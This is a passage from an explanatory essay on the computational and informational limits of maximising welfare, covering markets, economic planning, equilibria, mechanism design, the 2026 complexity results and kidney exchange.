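The theorem allows a household's values to take almost any form, as long as extra supplies never make it worse off. Nobody can remember a billion unrelated numbers, so real preferences presumably have shorter descriptions. A coordinator who knows their form needs to ask for much less information. If the items are identical, for example, households care only about how many they get, and the number of bits needed to come within a fixed percentage of the best total grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. But she has to know the form in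 advance, because she can't tell from the answers to a short questionnaire whether it left out a combination that matters.

### Prices as summaries

Economists argued about these costs long before anyone could measure them. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not plan rationally because, without markets in land, machines and materials, it would have no prices with which to compare their uses. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them where goods ran short and lowering them where goods piled up. In his best-known answer, from 1945, Friedrich Hayek argued that planners need facts about the "particular circumstances of time and place" that are too numerous for people to report to a central office, and that prices summarise these facts.

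Nisan and Segal confirm part of Hayek's argument by proving that any procedure that finds the best allocation must also reveal prices that support it, whether or not anyone uses money. In a later survey, Segal describes this result as a formal version of Hayek's insight.

Prices can serve as proof that an allocation is the best one. Suppose a fridge and a generator are for sale. Clinic A needs both to store vaccines, so the pair is worth 10 to it and either item alone is worth nothing. Clinic B can use either item and gains 6 from one or both. The best allocation gives both to clinic A. Suppose the seller charges clinic A 9 for the pair or 1 for a single item, and charges clinic B 7 for any purchase. Clinic A then does best by buying the pair, which gains it 1, and clinic B does best by buying nothing. The seller receives 9, compared with 8 if it sold one item to each clinic. Since payments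 cancel out, total welfare is the sum of the two clinics' gains and the seller's revenue. All three are as high as they can be at these prices, so no other allocation has a higher total.

Unlike ordinary prices, these vary from one buyer to another, and the price of the pair is not the sum of the item prices. Ordinary prices cannot work here because each item would have to cost at least 6 to stop clinic B from buying it. The pair would then cost at least 12, which clinic A would not pay.

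One price per good is enough in the economies theorists studied earlier, where goods are divisible and returns diminish, and also for indivisible items that are substitutes in a suitable sense. In general, though, supporting prices may need a separate entry for each of the $2^m - 1$ bundles of $m$ items. Hayek was right that an efficient procedure needs prices, but when items are strong complements, the list of prices can be as long as the information it is supposed to summarise.

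### Planning a whole economy

Suppose the planners somehow have all the information. Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimates how long they would need to calculate a plan. Shalizi, a statistician, uses linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed for planning production. The planners look for the list of outputs $y$ that maximises

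$$v \cdot y \quad \text{subject to} \quad Cy \leq x$$

Here $v$ gives the value of a unit of each good, $x$ lists the available resources, and $C$ states how much of each resource a unit of each good uses up. With $n$ variables, $c$ constraints and a permitted error of $\epsilon$, the best guarantee that Shalizi cites for the number of steps is proportional to

$$(c+n)^{3/2}\, n^2 \log(1/\epsilon)$$

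If constraints and variables grow together, the running time grows like $n^{3.5}$, so the problem is tractable, but a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet economy of 1983 had about 12 million distinct products. In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a problem of that size on a desktop computer in a few minutes. Shalizi generously assumes it takes one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different variables. With a thousand locations there are 12 billion variables, and computing one plan takes 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

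The exact figure matters less than the rate of growth, because the figure extrapolates a worst-case guarantee from the machines of 2012, and real economies may have structure that a program could exploit. Shalizi doubts that they split into nearly independent parts, since every industry draws on the same supply of labour. Accepting a rougher plan saves little time, because the running time depends only on the logarithm of the permitted error. Lange's proposal doesn't clearly help either, since nobody knows how to compute the optimal prices faster than the optimal plan.

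Fixed costs make the problem qualitatively harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much half empty as full. Linear programming cannot represent fixed costs like this, and the methods that do represent them have no general guarantee of finishing in polynomial time.

In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi answers readers who pointed to a much faster method by the computer scientist Paul Cockshott. That method takes a list of desired outputs and one fixed way of making each good, then adds up the resources required. If each good uses only a few inputs directly, the computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of goods. But planners still have to choose the outputs and the production methods, and those choices make planning slow. Shalizi concludes that the obstacle is scale rather than principle, and that planning works within limited domains,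 which will grow with computing power.

More computing power would not supply the inputs $C$, $x$ and $v$. Factory managers have reasons to lie about what their plants can produce, and Shalizi sees no good mathematical remedy for that. The values $v$ are even harder to obtain, because someone has to decide the relative worth of every good in every location, such as how many towels a nappy is worth. At one decision a second, a single planner would need about 380 years to set 12 billion values. Citizens could vote on summaries of competing plans, but officials would then have to fill in the details, which also requires value judgements.

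Markets spread the work of collecting this information over everyone who buys and sells. But this doesn't maximise welfare, because people's wants affect prices in proportion to the money they can spend. A hungry person with no money, for example, has no effect on the price of bread. Shalizi points out that weighting wants by money is also a choice of values.

### Agreeing on many objectives

Aran Nayebi studies a similar problem, in which people and AI systems have to agree on what the systems should aim for, in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), which first appeared as *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025). His model has $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, and $M$ objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective assigns a score from 0 to 1 to every possible state of the world. The agents start with different beliefs about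 which state is the true one, then exchange messages and update their beliefs. They agree when, with high probability, their expected scores on every objective are within $\epsilon$ of one another.

Nayebi proves that some cases require a number of bits of at least the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\epsilon)$$

even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. From this Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and recommends agreeing on a short list instead. The formula alone doesn't establish so much. For five agents, a hundred objectives and an error of 0.01, it comes to about 17,000 bits, or two kilobytes, multiplied by an unknown constant. The total becomes exponential only if the number of objectives or agents is itself exponential, for example if every state of the world needs an objective of its own. Whether human values are like that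 is a question about human values, and the theorem doesn't answer it.

The number of states, $D$, is probably the more serious obstacle, because it doubles with each yes/no feature added. For one natural class of protocols, Nayebi proves a bound that also grows in proportion to $D$ when the agents' initial beliefs are far enough apart.

Agents with limited computing power, who can learn about one another's beliefs only by sampling, may do much worse. In Nayebi's example, two such agents start from shared beliefs and need only come within one half of each other on a single objective. The upper bound on their work under one protocol is a number with about 19 trillion digits, though this doesn't show that agreement has to take that long. Nayebi also proves a lower bound for protocols that rely on sampling. Two agents who disagree only about a very rare state need about as many samples as it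 takes to come across that state, which can be exponential in $D$. The coordinator had the same difficulty with the dam that collapses once in a million releases.

### Predicting people who are predicting you

Knowing what people want isn't enough to predict what they will do. Suppose two villages share a blocked canal. Each week, a village can either clear its half or haul water by cart. Hauling gives it 4 whatever the other village does. Clearing gives it 10 if the other village also clears, and nothing otherwise.

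| | Village 2 clears | Village 2 hauls |
|---|---|---|
| Village 1 clears | 10, 10 | 0, 4 |
| Village 1 hauls | 4, 0 | 4, 4 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Both villages clearing is an equilibrium, with a total of 20, because neither gains by switching to hauling. Both hauling is also an equilibrium, because a village that clears alone gets nothing, but the total is only 8. In a third equilibrium, each village clears with probability 0.4, and the expected total is also 8.

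Replacing selfish villagers with utilitarians doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. If both villages are hauling and one switches to clearing, the total falls from 8 to 4. Let $q$ be the probability that village 2 clears. The expected total is $4 + 16q$ if village 1 clears and $8 - 4q$ if it hauls, so clearing is better only if $q$ is above one fifth. Village 2 makes the same calculation about village 1. Each can be right to haul, given what it expects of the other, although both would prefer the total of 20 they would get if both cleared.

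The coordinator could solve this by telling both villages to clear. If they believe her, neither has a reason to do otherwise. In a larger game, she first has to work out which equilibrium to announce. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that deciding whether a two-player game has an equilibrium with at least a given total welfare is NP-hard. Conitzer and Sandholm (2008), in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, showed that unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can always find an equilibrium whose welfare is even close to that of the best one.

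Conitzer and Sandholm turn a logical formula with $n$ variables into a game. Each player can name a literal (a variable marked true or false), a variable, a clause of the formula, or a safe option. The payoffs work as follows:

- Two players who name literals get $n - 1$ each, unless the literals contradict each other, in which case they get less.
- Naming a variable against a literal pays $n$, or nothing if the literal is about that variable.
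- Naming a clause against a literal pays $n$, or nothing if the literal makes that clause true.
- The safe option pays $n - 1$ against anything except itself, and a tiny amount if both players choose it.

If some assignment makes the formula true, both players can choose at random among its $n$ literals and earn $n - 1$ each. A player who named a variable or a clause instead would earn nothing at least one time in $n$, and so no more than $n - 1$ on average. If the assignment left a clause false, a player could earn $n$ every time by naming that clause, so choosing among the literals would not be an equilibrium. The only other equilibrium, which always exists, is for both players to take the safe option. The best equilibrium therefore has a total of $2(n-1)$ if the formula has a solution and close to zero if it doesn't, so even a rough approximation of that total would be enough to tell whether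 a solution exists.

In this result the input is the full table of payoffs. The coordinator can find the entry with the highest total and check each entry for stability in one pass. The difficulty comes from equilibria in which players randomise, since there are exponentially many sets of options they might randomise over. Finding any equilibrium, even a bad one, is also believed to be hard, though probably not NP-hard. It is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution.

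With many players, finding the best equilibrium can be hard even when finding the best outcome is easy. *Some coordination problems are harder than others* (2023) studies social networks in which each person chooses between two actions. When people benefit from doing the same as their neighbours, maximising total welfare is tractable, but finding the equilibrium with the highest welfare is NP-hard. When they benefit from doing the opposite, as two shops might by opening on different days, both problems are NP-hard. A coordinator who can give orders may therefore face an easier calculation than one who can only suggest actions people will want to take.

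### Teams that see different things

Agents with the same goal can still be hard to coordinate. Suppose two crews control the upper and lower gates of a river. Each crew sees only its own gauge, and the crews cannot communicate. Before they set out, a coordinator gives each crew a policy that specifies what to do after every possible series of readings.

An agent who saw both gauges could condense all the readings into a probability for each state of the river, as in the single-agent planning problem. The two crews share no such summary. The upper crew's best action depends on what the lower crew will do, which depends on the lower crew's policy and on readings the upper crew hasn't seen. The coordinator therefore has to choose the two policies together. With two possible readings and two actions, a policy for five decisions has 31 entries, so there are $2^{31}$ policies for each crew and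 $2^{62}$ pairs, or about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$. For twelve decisions, the number of pairs has nearly 2,500 digits.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) proves that this problem is NEXP-complete for a finite horizon, even with two agents. It is in NEXP because a pair of policies is a certificate of exponential length. Like every NEXP-complete problem, it provably cannot be solved in polynomial time.

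Communication helps if the crews can share everything they observe without using time or other resources, because they can then act as one agent who sees everything. If messages do use resources, the plan must also specify when to send them. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, find that allowing agents to communicate doesn't lower the worst-case complexity of any of the classes of problem they study. They also identify easier classes, in which each agent's actions affect only its own part of the world and the team has a fixed goal to reach, and some of these can be solved in polynomial time. Two crews repairing separate roads may fit one of these classes, but crews working on the same river don't, because each crew's work affects the other's part of the river.

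### Paying people to tell the truth

The coordinator's calculation is only as good as the reports it starts from, and people who want more supplies have a reason to exaggerate. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, named after three economists, removes that reason by means of payments. The coordinator chooses the allocation $a$ with the highest total reported value. Each person then pays the amount by which her presence reduces the total for everyone else. If $v_i$ is person $i$'s true value and $r_j$ is what person $j$ reports, her payoff is

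$$v_i(a) + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(a) - h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the total that the others would have had without her. She can't affect $h_i$, so she wants the coordinator to maximise the first two terms. If she reports her true values, that is exactly what the coordinator does, so no lie can leave her better off.

The argument fails if the coordinator can't find the best allocation. Suppose a hospital values a fridge and a generator at 10 together but at 0 separately. A dairy values the fridge at 8, and a mill values the generator at 7. The best allocation gives the fridge to the dairy and the generator to the mill, for a total value of 15. The coordinator uses a quick method that accepts the highest bid first and then any other bids that still fit. With honest bids, the hospital gets both items and the total is 10.

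The dairy can do better by bidding 11. It then gets the fridge, the hospital's bid no longer fits, and the mill gets the generator. The others would have had 10 without the dairy and now have 7, so the dairy pays 3 for a fridge worth 8 to it and gains 5. Under exact optimisation, it would have gained the same amount by bidding its true value.

This lie raises total welfare from 10 to 15. The payments tie each person's payoff to total welfare, so someone who knows what the others value and that they are honest lies only when the lie raises the total. Nisan and Segal show that when people share correct beliefs about how likely different values are, the strategies that maximise expected welfare form an equilibrium even if the procedure is only approximate.

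But the dairy may not know how much the generator is worth to the mill. Suppose it is worth 7 or 1, with equal probability. Bidding 11 then gains the dairy 5 if the value is 7 and loses it 1 if the value is 1, so the dairy still gains 2 on average. When the value is 1, the lie lowers the total from 10 to 9. The participants are now doing part of the search that the coordinator couldn't do, with less information than honest reports would have given her. They may also have to guess which of several equilibria the others expect, as the two villages did.

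A different payment rule can restore honest reporting. *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* describes one for bidders who each want one particular bundle, in which every winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. The hospital would pay 8, since it wins as long as it outbids the dairy. If the dairy exaggerated enough to win, it would pay 10 for a fridge worth 8 to it, so it has no reason to exaggerate. The reports are honest, but the hospital still gets both items and the total is still 10.

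## What the hardness results assume and how far they reach

Some of the hardness results in the last four sections have unconditional proofs. The rest depend on conjectures, and in late 2026 AI systems refuted one of these conjectures and proved two related ones. Most of the results describe only the worst case, so a coordinator who faces an NP-hard problem may still be able to solve her own instance.

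### Results that need no conjecture

The bounds for value oracles, simulators and communication are on the number of queries or bits, not the number of computation steps. They would hold even if every problem in NP could be solved quickly, because the coordinator can't calculate the value of an allocation it hasn't asked about. The undecidability of planning with hidden states and no limit on the horizon also doesn't depend on whether P equals NP.

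Problems that are complete for EXP or NEXP, such as directing two river crews who see different gauges, provably take more than polynomial time. The argument goes back to Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965. It uses a program D that takes the text of any yes/no program, runs that program on its own text for up to $2^n$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the text, and gives the opposite answer. D takes exponential time. If some polynomial-time program always agreed with D, then with enough blank lines added to its text it would finish within $2^n$ steps, and D would give the opposite answer. So no polynomial-time program can do what D does.

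This argument can't separate P from NP. It works by simulating one program inside another, so it would still work if every program could consult the same oracle. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that P and NP are equal with some oracles and different with others, so an argument that works for every oracle can't settle the question.

A proof that P and NP differ would have to rule out every fast method of telling whether a network contains a large clique, including methods that don't search for one. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of a test that uses the gaps between certain numbers computed from the network's table of links. That test doesn't work, but no one has shown that every such method fails.

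### If P equals NP

Whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026). Whether P equals PSPACE is open too. In June, Fortnow wrote that theorists had no viable approach to P versus NP and that he didn't expect a proof in his lifetime. OpenAI then tried an internal model on about 4,000 open mathematical problems and published 372 results on 6 October. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson called that day one of the biggest in mathematical history, but noted that the results didn't include a proof of P ≠ NP (Aaronson, 2026). Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that by late November, after further results, Aaronson felt for the first time that such a proof might not be far off.

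If P turned out to equal NP, only some of the hard problems would become tractable.

| Problem | What its hardness depends on | If P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the best option with a value oracle | Nothing unproved | Still hard |
| Directing two crews who see different gauges | Nothing unproved | Still hard |
| Planning a fixed number of weeks with hidden states | P ≠ PSPACE | Possibly still hard |
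| Computing expected welfare exactly in a Bayesian network | Exact counting takes more than polynomial time | Possibly still hard |
| Packing bundles, or maximising the minimum | P ≠ NP | Tractable |

If P equalled NP, estimating expected welfare to within a fixed relative error would also become tractable, since a randomised method can do this using a program for satisfiability. But a tractable method might still be too slow to use. A method for satisfiability that took $n^{100}$ steps on an input of $n$ symbols would be enough to prove that P equals NP, yet it would need $10^{100}$ steps for an input of ten symbols.

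### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P ≠ NP, NP-hard problems take more than polynomial time, but they might not take exponential time. To argue that they do, theorists rely on the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which every condition is an "or" of at most three variables, each of which may be negated. The hypothesis is that for some constant $s$ above zero, no method can solve every instance with $n$ variables in $2^{sn}$ steps.

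The hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation by one of its models, and Anthropic published another a few hours later. Both companies say that their models found the method on 16 October, as Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports. Aaronson describes the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

$$\exp\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)$$

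Because $\sqrt{\log n}$ grows without limit, this eventually falls below $2^{sn}$ for every constant $s$. But the growth is very slow, and $\sqrt{\log n}$ only doubles between a thousand variables and a trillion. According to Tamindir, Anthropic's paper states that the result gives no information about solving formulas in practice.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's algorithm also counts the exact number of solutions to any formula with a fixed limit on the number of variables per condition, using only a polynomial amount of memory. The coordinator could use it to compute the probability that every village has an open road, since each village's condition involves only two roads. The number of steps would still grow faster than any polynomial in the number of roads, but not exponentially.

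In *Which Problems Have Strongly Exponential Complexity?* (2001), Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane showed that if 3-SAT has a subexponential method, so does the clique problem, with running time measured against the number of points in the network. The largest group of actions with no clashes could then also be found in subexponential time. NP-hardness alone therefore does not show that a welfare problem takes exponential time.

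The coordinator with 300 yes/no decisions and an arbitrary welfare formula benefits less from the algorithm. To apply it, she has to break her formula into conditions with three variables each, and the standard method adds a variable for every "and" and "or". The running time is then subexponential in the length of the formula, which may be many times the number of decisions. For a long formula, trying all $2^{300}$ combinations could still take fewer steps than running the algorithm.

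A lower bound that assumed the hypothesis now has no support, though it may still be true. One example is the bound that Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag proved for inference in Bayesian networks of large treewidth. The fast methods for low treewidth don't depend on the hypothesis, and exact inference in arbitrary networks is still #P-hard.

Hundreds of other studies relied on the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Many of their bounds could probably still hold in a weaker form. OpenAI's algorithm still takes more than $2^{n^{0.99}}$ time for large $n$, so theorists could assume that 3-SAT takes at least that long and reuse the same reductions.

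More precise bounds have also lost their support. Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022) describe three hypotheses that theorists used to argue that known methods were close to the best possible. One was the strong exponential time hypothesis, which states that the best possible running time approaches $2^n$ as the number of variables allowed per condition rises. OpenAI's algorithm refutes this too, because it works for any fixed limit on that number.

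The other two hypotheses concerned problems already known to be tractable, including finding the shortest route between every pair of $n$ places. In early October, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Josh Alman refuted both, using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model. Their method for shortest routes takes about $n^{2.9995}$ steps, while theorists had expected no method to do much better than $n^3$. For a million places, the two formulas differ by less than 1%.

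### The Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI's October release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Under the conjecture, it is NP-hard in some problems to find even a very rough approximation to the best answer.

Suppose villages share a radio channel with a repeating cycle of $p$ time slots. Each rule in a long list requires one village to transmit a certain number of slots after another. If all the rules are compatible, a coordinator can give one village any slot and work out the rest by following the rules from village to village. This takes one pass through the list.

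Now suppose the best schedule satisfies only 99% of the rules. Under the conjecture, now a theorem, finding a schedule that satisfies even 1% of them is NP-hard if $p$ is large enough. (A random schedule satisfies one rule in $p$ on average, so $p$ must exceed 100.) Suppose each rule is one household's request, and the household has well-being 1 if the schedule satisfies the request and 0 otherwise. Then no fast method can guarantee even a ninetieth of the highest possible total well-being unless P equals NP.

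The result matters well beyond schedules of this kind. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explains that the conjecture identifies the best algorithm for every problem that involves satisfying as many constraints as possible, such as the seating preferences of wedding guests. Aaronson adds that, for many optimisation problems, the conjecture implies that improving even slightly on the standard approximation method is NP-hard. These limits used to depend on both the Unique Games Conjecture and P ≠ NP, but since October they have depended only on P ≠ NP.

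### VP and VNP

In 1979 Leslie Valiant defined VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP. VP is roughly the set of polynomials that a computer can evaluate with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. VNP also contains certain sums with exponentially many terms. *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (2024) notes Valiant's proof that one of these sums, the permanent, is complete for VNP.

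The permanent can arise in a simple welfare calculation. Suppose a lottery sends $n$ crews to $n$ villages, one crew to each, and all $n!$ assignments are equally likely. Let $a_{ij}$ be the well-being of village $j$ if crew $i$ serves it. If $W$ is the product, expected welfare is

$$\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\prod_{i=1}^{n} a_{i\,\sigma(i)}$$

where the outer sum runs over all the assignments $\sigma$, and $\sigma(i)$ is the village that crew $i$ serves. This sum is the permanent of the table of values. With two crews it is $a_{11}a_{22} + a_{12}a_{21}$. The determinant differs from it only in having minus signs in front of half the terms, here $a_{11}a_{22} - a_{12}a_{21}$, but these signs allow so many cancellations that a computer can find it in about $n^3$ operations.

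kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* reports that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs that VP and VNP are different. The proofs imply that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial. A coordinator who maximises the product therefore can't efficiently compute the expected welfare of a large lottery by adding and multiplying the values in the table. If she maximises the sum instead, she can add up all the values and divide by $n$.

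The theorem doesn't settle P versus NP, because an ordinary program can do more than add and multiply. For example, it can examine the digits of a number and choose its next step accordingly. Finding out whether a cheap route exists also doesn't require computing an algebraic expression that sums over all routes, as Eurasia Review points out. A coordinator who needs only an estimate can still average the product over randomly drawn assignments.

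### Worst cases and typical cases

Even if P and NP differ, an NP-hard problem may have many easy instances. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of places is NP-hard, for example, and trying every order would take impossibly long for 24,978 places in Sweden, but researchers have found the shortest route through them. Eurasia Review reports that Keld Helsgaun found a route in March 2003, and that by June researchers had shown that no route could be more than about 0.01% shorter. In May 2004, after the equivalent of 85 years of computation on a single computer, they proved that Helsgaun's route was the shortest.

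Programs for satisfiability have improved in a similar way. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, quoted in Aaronson's *Introducing some British people to P vs. NP*, writes that they are now far more efficient than anyone dared to expect before 2000, though theorists still don't fully understand why. There is also no general theorem that most instances are easy. Aaronson writes in *P vs. NP for Dummies* that asking whether fast methods exist for *most* inputs leads to a problem about as difficult as P versus NP.

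Some problems are provably hard in the typical case. One example is the diner's search for a single good salad, hidden at random among the rest, when the diner can identify it only by tasting. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture.

### Kidney exchange

Kidney exchange is a welfare problem that people solve in practice even though it is NP-hard. Many patients with kidney failure have a relative or friend who would donate a kidney but is not a match. Two such pairs can swap donors if each donor matches the other pair's patient. In a three-way exchange, the first donor gives to the second patient, the second donor to the third patient, and the third donor to the first patient.

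Hospitals usually perform all the operations in a kidney exchange at the same time, because a donor whose partner had already received a kidney could back out. This limits how many pairs can take part, since even three pairs need six operations. In *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets* (2007), David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm prove that maximising the number of transplants is NP-hard when each exchange can involve at most three pairs. The problem is tractable if exchanges are limited to two pairs, or if there is no limit on the number of pairs.

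One choice can block better ones, as with the projects that needed overlapping supplies. A swap between two pairs produces two transplants, but it may rule out two three-way exchanges that together would have produced six.

Abraham and colleagues solve the problem with integer programming. Let $x_c$ be 1 if the hospitals carry out exchange $c$ and 0 if not, and let $|c|$ be the number of pairs in it. The program maximises

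$$\sum_c |c|\,x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \ni i} x_c \leq 1 \ \text{ for every pair } i$$

The condition limits each pair to at most one exchange. The program first solves a version of the problem in which $x_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. This version is a linear program, which is tractable, and its maximum can't be lower than the true one. For example, if five pairs form a ring and each can swap only with its two neighbours, carrying out "half" of each of the five swaps gives a maximum of 5 transplants, while the true maximum is 4.

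To close the gap, the program picks one swap and considers two cases, with and without it. In this example the linear program gives an upper bound of 4 in both cases, and two separate swaps achieve 4, so the search ends. In larger problems the program keeps splitting cases and drops any case whose upper bound is no better than a solution it has already found.

With 10,000 pairs there could be more than 300 billion three-way exchanges, too many to list. The algorithm therefore starts with a small selection. It solves the linear program for that selection, which assigns a value to each pair, and then searches for an omitted exchange that would yield more transplants than the combined value of its pairs. If it finds one, it adds it and solves again. If there is none, the omitted exchanges can't raise the upper bound. Abraham and colleagues used this method to solve simulated instances with 10,000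 pairs, about the size they expected for a national exchange in the United States.

National programmes use integer programming too. David Manlove and Gregg O'Malley report in *Paired and Altruistic Kidney Donation in the UK* that Britain's health service has used their software since 2008 to select exchanges. The software optimises several criteria besides the number of transplants.

The method works well because the problem splits into small parts whose values add up and the linear program usually gives an upper bound close to the true maximum. A tight bound lets the solver discard most cases early and prove that its final answer is the best one. Everyone involved also agrees on much of what counts as a good result before the calculation begins.

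Many moral problems have none of these features. Suppose sixty actions are each worth 1 and every two of them clash, so only one is possible. If the program has a separate condition for each clashing pair, setting every $x$ to one half satisfies them all. This gives an upper bound of 30 when the true maximum is 1, which is too loose to rule out much. A better formulation would fix this example, but there is no guarantee of finding one when the clashes form a complicated pattern. If a plan's effects depend on all of its actions together, there may be no small parts to add up.

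Kidney exchange is harder than the problem the program solves. A pair used today won't be available for a patient who arrives next month, so maximising transplants over several years requires planning under uncertainty. Some planned exchanges also fall through when a final test shows that a donor and a patient don't match. The best set of exchanges on the day therefore may not have the best expected consequences.

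### Faster hardware and quantum computers

A computer a thousand times faster can handle an instance ten times larger if the number of steps grows like $n^3$, but only ten more yes/no decisions if the number of steps grows like $2^n$.

Quantum computers can improve on this to a limited extent. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that searches $N$ options in about $\sqrt{N}$ steps, which roughly doubles the number of yes/no decisions a search can handle. RBC-Ukraine's *8 квадрильйонів років на перевірку* compares how long each kind of computer needs to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For twenty cities, an ordinary computer trying every order takes 77 years, and Grover's method takes two seconds. For thirty, the times are 8.4 quadrillion years and six months. These figures assume that a quantum computer performs each step as quickly as an ordinary one.

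A better algorithm on an ordinary computer can save even more time than Grover's search. At the same billion steps a second, Bellman's method, which stores partial routes, takes about 16 minutes for thirty cities, though it needs enough memory for tens of billions of entries. It saves time by reusing results for the parts that routes share, which Grover's search does not do.

Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum search using only a value oracle can do substantially better than Grover's. Grover's search also needs a quantum version of the oracle, which can be built from a program that computes welfare. If the coordinator has to ask households what each allocation is worth to them, Grover's search won't reduce the number of questions, because households can't act as a quantum oracle.

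Peter Shor's quantum method for factoring numbers is exponentially faster than any known ordinary method, but it relies on a mathematical pattern in the problem. In 2008 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that exponential quantum speedups always need structure in the problem, at least when speed is measured by how many times a computer consults its input. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that the company Physical Superintelligence announced an AI-written proof of the conjecture on 6 November 2026. A quantum computer therefore gives no exponential speedup on a welfare problem that is just a long list of unrelated values.

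## Approximate answers and problems with helpful structure

A coordinator who cannot find the best allocation may still be able to find one that is provably worth at least half as much. A method's approximation ratio is the share of the best possible value that it guarantees in every case. Some NP-hard problems have fast methods with a good ratio, but for others, no fast method can guarantee any fixed ratio, however small, unless P equals NP.

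### Diminishing returns

The difference depends mostly on how supplies interact. A household has diminishing returns if a supply never adds more to what it has when it already has more. Let $v(S)$ be the value of a set of supplies $S$, and let $v(x \mid S) = v(S \cup \{x\}) - v(S)$ be what supply $x$ adds to it. The condition is

$$v(x \mid T) \leq v(x \mid S) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T$$

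Mathematicians call such values submodular. Additive values are submodular, and so are those of a clinic that can use only one generator. The values of the clinic without electricity are not, because a generator adds 3 if the clinic has nothing and 8 if it already has the fridge.

Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002) prove in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* that finding the best total is still NP-hard with diminishing returns, even for two households. In an example with the same supplies as before, worth 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, household 1 gains exactly those amounts. Household 2 gains twice as much from each supply until its well-being reaches 30. The total can reach 45 only if household 2 receives supplies whose numbers add up to exactly 15. If they add up to less, some supplies do half the good they could, and if they add up to more, some of their value is wasted. Finding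 the best allocation therefore means solving the subset sum problem.

### The greedy method

Lehmann and colleagues also give a fast method with a guarantee. The coordinator goes through the supplies one at a time, in any order, and gives each to the household that gains most from it, given what that household already has. Computer scientists call such a method greedy because it takes the largest immediate gain and never revises a choice.

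Suppose two villages need water. East can use only a limited amount, so its well-being never rises above 12.

| | Pump | Cart | Jerrycans | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 10 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| West | 9 | 3 | 1 | none |

The greedy method gives the pump to East, which gains 10 from it, while West would gain 9. East can now gain only 2 from the cart, so the cart goes to West, which gains 3. The jerrycans go to East, which gains 2, while West would gain 1. The total is 15. The best allocation gives the pump to West and the rest to East, for a total of 21, so the greedy method achieves 71% of the best total.

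To see why it always attains at least half, suppose the coordinator gives the first supply, $x$, to household $j$, which gains $p$. Compare the best total before this step with the best total she can still add after it. One way to continue is to follow the original best allocation for all the other supplies. This can lose value in two ways:

- The household that should have received $x$ has to do without it. That costs at most $p$, because $x$ alone is worth at most $p$ to any household, and diminishing returns mean that it adds no more to other supplies.
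- Household $j$ may gain less from its other supplies because it already has $x$. If those supplies are worth $v(S)$ alone, they still add at least $v(S) - p$, so this also costs at most $p$.

The best total still available therefore falls by at most $2p$ while the coordinator gains $p$. The remaining problem has the same form, so this bound holds at every step. When she has handed out everything, nothing more is available, so the best total at the start was at most twice what she has gained. In the example, the best total still available falls from 21 to 5, then to 2 and then to 0, while she gains 10, 3 and 2.

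This method cannot guarantee more than half of the best total. Suppose a hose is worth 1 to either of two households, a bucket is worth 1 to the first household and nothing to the second, and the first household can use only one of the two items. If the coordinator breaks the tie by giving the hose to the first household, the bucket adds nothing and the total is 1. Giving the bucket to the first household and the hose to the second would make the total 2, which is the best possible.

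The order in which the supplies are assigned also matters. If the coordinator with the two villages had started with the cart and the jerrycans, both would have gone to East, the pump would have gone to West, and she would have reached the best total of 21. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the next supply should be the one with the largest difference between its highest and second-highest gains, but they don't prove that this improves the guarantee.

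### From one half to 63%

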